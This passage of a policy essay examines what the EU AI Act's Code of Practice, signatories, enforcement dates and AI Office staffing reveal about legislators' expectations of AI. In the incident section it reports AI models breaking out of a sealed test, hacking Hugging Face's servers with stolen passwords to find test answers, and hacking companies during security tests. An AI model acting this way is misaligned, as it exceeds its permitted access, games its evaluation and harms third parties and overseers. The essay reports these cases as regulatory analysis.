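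The Code includes the three measures that stood out in the survey, but its whistleblower protections are weaker than those in an earlier draft. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have had companies promise not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks to the AI Office, and to tell staff every year how to do so. The final text lists this as one of seven examples of a good "risk culture". The chairs were not satisfied with the result, and in a statement published with the final chapter they called whistleblower protection a legal gap and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for reports.

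The same third draft dropped all the performance indicators, including the 100% target for forecasts. The number of safety commitments also fell, from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final version. This was partly because the drafters combined related commitments, and the final text is still very detailed.

### Whose expectations

The Code is good evidence of what its chairs expected. They wrote in every draft that it should suit "the next generation of models". Under the final version, published in July 2025, companies should take current research trends into account when they look for risks. In their closing statement, the chairs called AI "likely the defining technology of our time". They also complained that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and proposed a foresight unit to do so.

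The code is much weaker evidence of what the legislators expected. They asked for a code that identified systemic risks and took account of international approaches, and the chairs followed those instructions. But the legislators left the writing to a group that included well-known advocates of preparing for extreme risks and drew on safety frameworks AI companies had already adopted.

In March 2025 Parliament's negotiators and representatives of the Spanish presidency also wrote to Virkkunen to express "great concern" about the third draft. According to the civil society letter, they saw no reason to narrow systemic risks by severity, because the Act already covered significant harm of any kind, including harm from a model's reach. The negotiators had an interest in defending their own reading of the law, but they also knew what they had meant. They would have had little reason to protest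 when the experts put the four compulsory risks first if those had been their main fears in 2023.

On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the final version as an adequate way to comply with the Act. The EU therefore endorsed the requirement that providers make forecasts, regardless of who proposed it. But a regulator can want forecasts without believing that the next risk tier is close, just as a bank supervisor can ask banks about a recession it doesn't expect.

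### Who signed

More than twenty companies had signed the Code by 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply (European Commission, 2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had opposed the stricter tier in 2023. Many of the others were small firms with no model near the threshold, so the safety chapter did not apply to them. No Chinese developer was among the initial signatories.

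Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He didn't say which measures he meant, but Article 55 includes neither forecasts nor outside testing before release. The Act does require state-of-the-art evaluation, however, and that requirement needed defining. Meta still had to comply with the Act by other means.

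xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed all three chapters with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. None of the three companies singled out the duty to forecast, although it was new in EU law. Leading developers already made forecasts of this kind for their own planning, and it would have cost them little to write some of them down.

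Kaplan also cited an open letter to von der Leyen from the heads of nearly 50 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz. In the letter, published on 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, they asked her to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The pause would have covered the rules for general-purpose models, due that August, and those for high-risk uses, due a year later. The companies complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and thought a delay would show investors that Europe was serious about competitiveness, but they did not argue that AI was progressing too slowly to need rules.

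Most of these companies use AI models rather than develop them, so the high-risk rules mattered more to them than the safety chapter. Mistral was the exception. Its chief executive signed the letter and, about a week later, said that the company would sign the Code. These positions are compatible, since a company can want the rules delayed and still prefer to know how to comply if they aren't.

The next day, the Commission's spokesperson said there would be no pause and no grace period. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 gave the companies part of what they had asked for by postponing the rules for high-risk uses, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

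## The enforcement timetable and the AI Office's staff

The rules for general-purpose models were among the first parts of the Act to apply, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Legislators who expected dangerous models soon would have wanted early deadlines and a well-staffed regulator, so the dates and staff numbers give some indication of how urgent they thought the matter was. But deadlines also depend on how long rules take to prepare, and staff numbers depend on the EU budget.

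### Early duties, late powers

The 2024 Act staggered its start over three years. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of the dates:

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to investigate and fine GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
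| High-risk uses, such as hiring and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for GPAI models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The makers of new general-purpose models had a year to prepare after the Act entered into force, while companies with high-risk systems had two or three. Among the main rules, only the bans took effect sooner. This order would suit legislators who thought the models were developing too fast for their rules to wait for the rest of the law.

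The earlier start for the rules on general-purpose models also has a practical explanation. The high-risk rules depend on technical standards and on authorities in all 27 member states, and both were late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight governments had told the Commission their contact point for market surveillance. The rules for general-purpose models needed only a code of practice and a single regulator, so they could start earlier regardless of what anyone expected of AI.

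The same dates would have looked slow to someone who expected transformative AI within a few years. Negotiators agreed on the rules in December 2023, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until almost 32 months later. In May 2025, von der Leyen forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in the same year that the Commission's enforcement powers began.

Legislators could have allowed enforcement sooner, as they did under the Digital Services Act. The largest platforms had to comply with that law from August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under the AI Act, model makers had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The European Commission says the AI Office used the time for "technical compliance dialogues", in which it received information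 and helped companies improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It still prefers these talks to formal measures, and told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

The Commission's lack of enforcement powers mattered when it wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried officials. Anthropic declined a meeting about the model with MEPs and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, could only promise that it would get access "if needed" once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic offered ENISA access, though it was not required to.

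The deadline for older models was the most lenient. GPT-4, the best-known model above the compute threshold when negotiators set the threshold, came out in March 2023 and could have stayed on the market for more than four years before it had to comply. Legislators who feared GPT-4 itself would probably not have waited that long, but those who expected rapid progress might have accepted the delay. OpenAI would probably have replaced GPT-4 by then, and new models had to comply from their first day on the market. But grace periods for existing products are common in EU law, so the drafters may not have had either consideration in mind.

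### What the omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026, in time to stop the high-risk rules from applying that August. The European Parliament said the delay would allow time to put the necessary standards and support in place. The deal also removed overlapping requirements for machinery, extended some small-company exemptions to slightly larger firms, and banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reported that the ban took effect on 2 December.

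WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) pointed out that the omnibus did not affect the August 2026 powers over general-purpose models. The duties for these models now apply 28 months before those for high-risk uses, instead of 12. The heads of nearly 50 European companies had asked for a delay to both sets of rules, but legislators delayed only those for high-risk uses.

This is some evidence that they still thought the rules for the most capable models were needed soon. However, leaving those dates alone was also the easier choice, because the Code of Practice had been ready since July 2025 and most leading Western developers had signed at least part of it, whereas companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards.

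### 145 people

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 people in six teams in late July 2026, according to an official. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34.

Other counts of the safety unit differ slightly. Stan (2026) gave a figure of 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Virkkunen told a Polish MEP that the unit had more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

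The critics therefore object mostly to the plan, which dates from a time when the threshold covered a handful of models. In August 2026 the office sent questions to more than 30 companies, so the safety unit had little more than one person for each. Not all of those companies had models in the stricter tier, however. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had organised an open letter on enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

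The Commission has asked for 38 more posts to carry out its new enforcement tasks. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so the new staff will start months after the enforcement powers take effect.

The scientific panel's 60 experts can help evaluate models and raise alerts, but they were not in place for most of the first year of the new duties. The Commission adopted the rules for setting up the panel in March 2025 and appointed its members 15 months later.

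The Commission was also late with its procedures, publishing draft rules for evaluations and fines in March 2026, less than five months before it could use them. Under the draft, officials could inspect a model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on with the same access as the provider's own employees. They could also order the provider to switch off logging that might reveal how they were testing the model. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed these powers but noted that the draft did not say how long an evaluation should last. He also wanted officials to be able to test versions without safeguards, as the Code requires of companies' own testers.

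These preparations don't look like those of an institution that had expected since 2023 to be supervising near-human AI by 2026. Low expectations are only one possible reason for a small office, though. Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and the Commission has to compete for them with the companies it supervises.

### An incident twelve days early

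On 21 July 2026, twelve days before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI disclosed that its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more powerful unreleased model had broken out of a sealed test environment. The models found unknown software flaws and used them, along with stolen passwords, to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for the answers to the security test they were taking, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

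Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act with Tudorache, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face incident from a corporate blog post. Commission officials disputed this, telling reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public (Foo, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the Commission knew and Parliament did not.

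Stronger evidence soon emerged for Benifei's broader worry that the EU depends on companies to come forward. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by September the Commission had acknowledged that OpenAI never filed a required report about an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents like these. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. It is unclear how the AI Office can use its powers over an unreleased model. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, likewise described the Act's application to the Hugging Face breach as unclear, because the Act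 generally exempts testing before release.

The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the duties for the most advanced models apply from the start of the "large pre-training run" until the model's retirement. Article 55 supports this, since it requires companies to assess systemic risks that arise during development. But the Commission's strongest powers, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, are of little use against one that was never on sale. The case is easier for Sol than for the unreleased model, although the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

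Legislators in 2023 had some idea that a model could be dangerous before release, since they named loss of control in a recital and mentioned development in Article 55. Yet they built most of the enforcement on the assumption that a dangerous model would reach people as a product. If they had seriously expected models to act on their own, they would probably have said more clearly what happens when one escapes from a laboratory.

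### From questions to more questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions covered how companies secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about Article 55. The office also pressed companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

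Christoph had suggested in May that the office start by asking every signatory of the Code how it was keeping its commitments, because waiting for a specific failure would look reactive. Judging by the number of companies, the office seems to have planned something similar, even if the summer's incidents made security an obvious subject. The office also opened a complaints tool, a channel for firms that build on other companies' models, and a tool for whistleblowers, which the Code's chairs had requested a year earlier.

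The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explained that a request for information is only a preliminary step towards a possible formal investigation. The Commission's language was much stronger than its measures. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall the models.

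In October Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Some were specifically about the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, and the AI Office had sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

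By then the critics included Axel Voss, a member of von der Leyen's own political family who had argued for stricter copyright rules in 2023. He said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. The New York Times found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement and that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act down. It also reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow.

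After the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Fear of such a reaction could also explain slow enforcement in 2026, which is therefore poor evidence that officials expected little from AI. In September 2026, von der Leyen said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, while the AI Office was still at the stage of sending questionnaires.

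In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Three civil society groups, joined by two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then urged EU leaders to do more than make requests, by carrying out evaluations, imposing fines and, if necessary, removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies report about their computing and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on the companies' own declarations.

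The officials were at least following the technology more closely than the Code's chairs had found them to be in 2025. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later one of its authors presented a "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe" to the AI Board, where the member states are represented.
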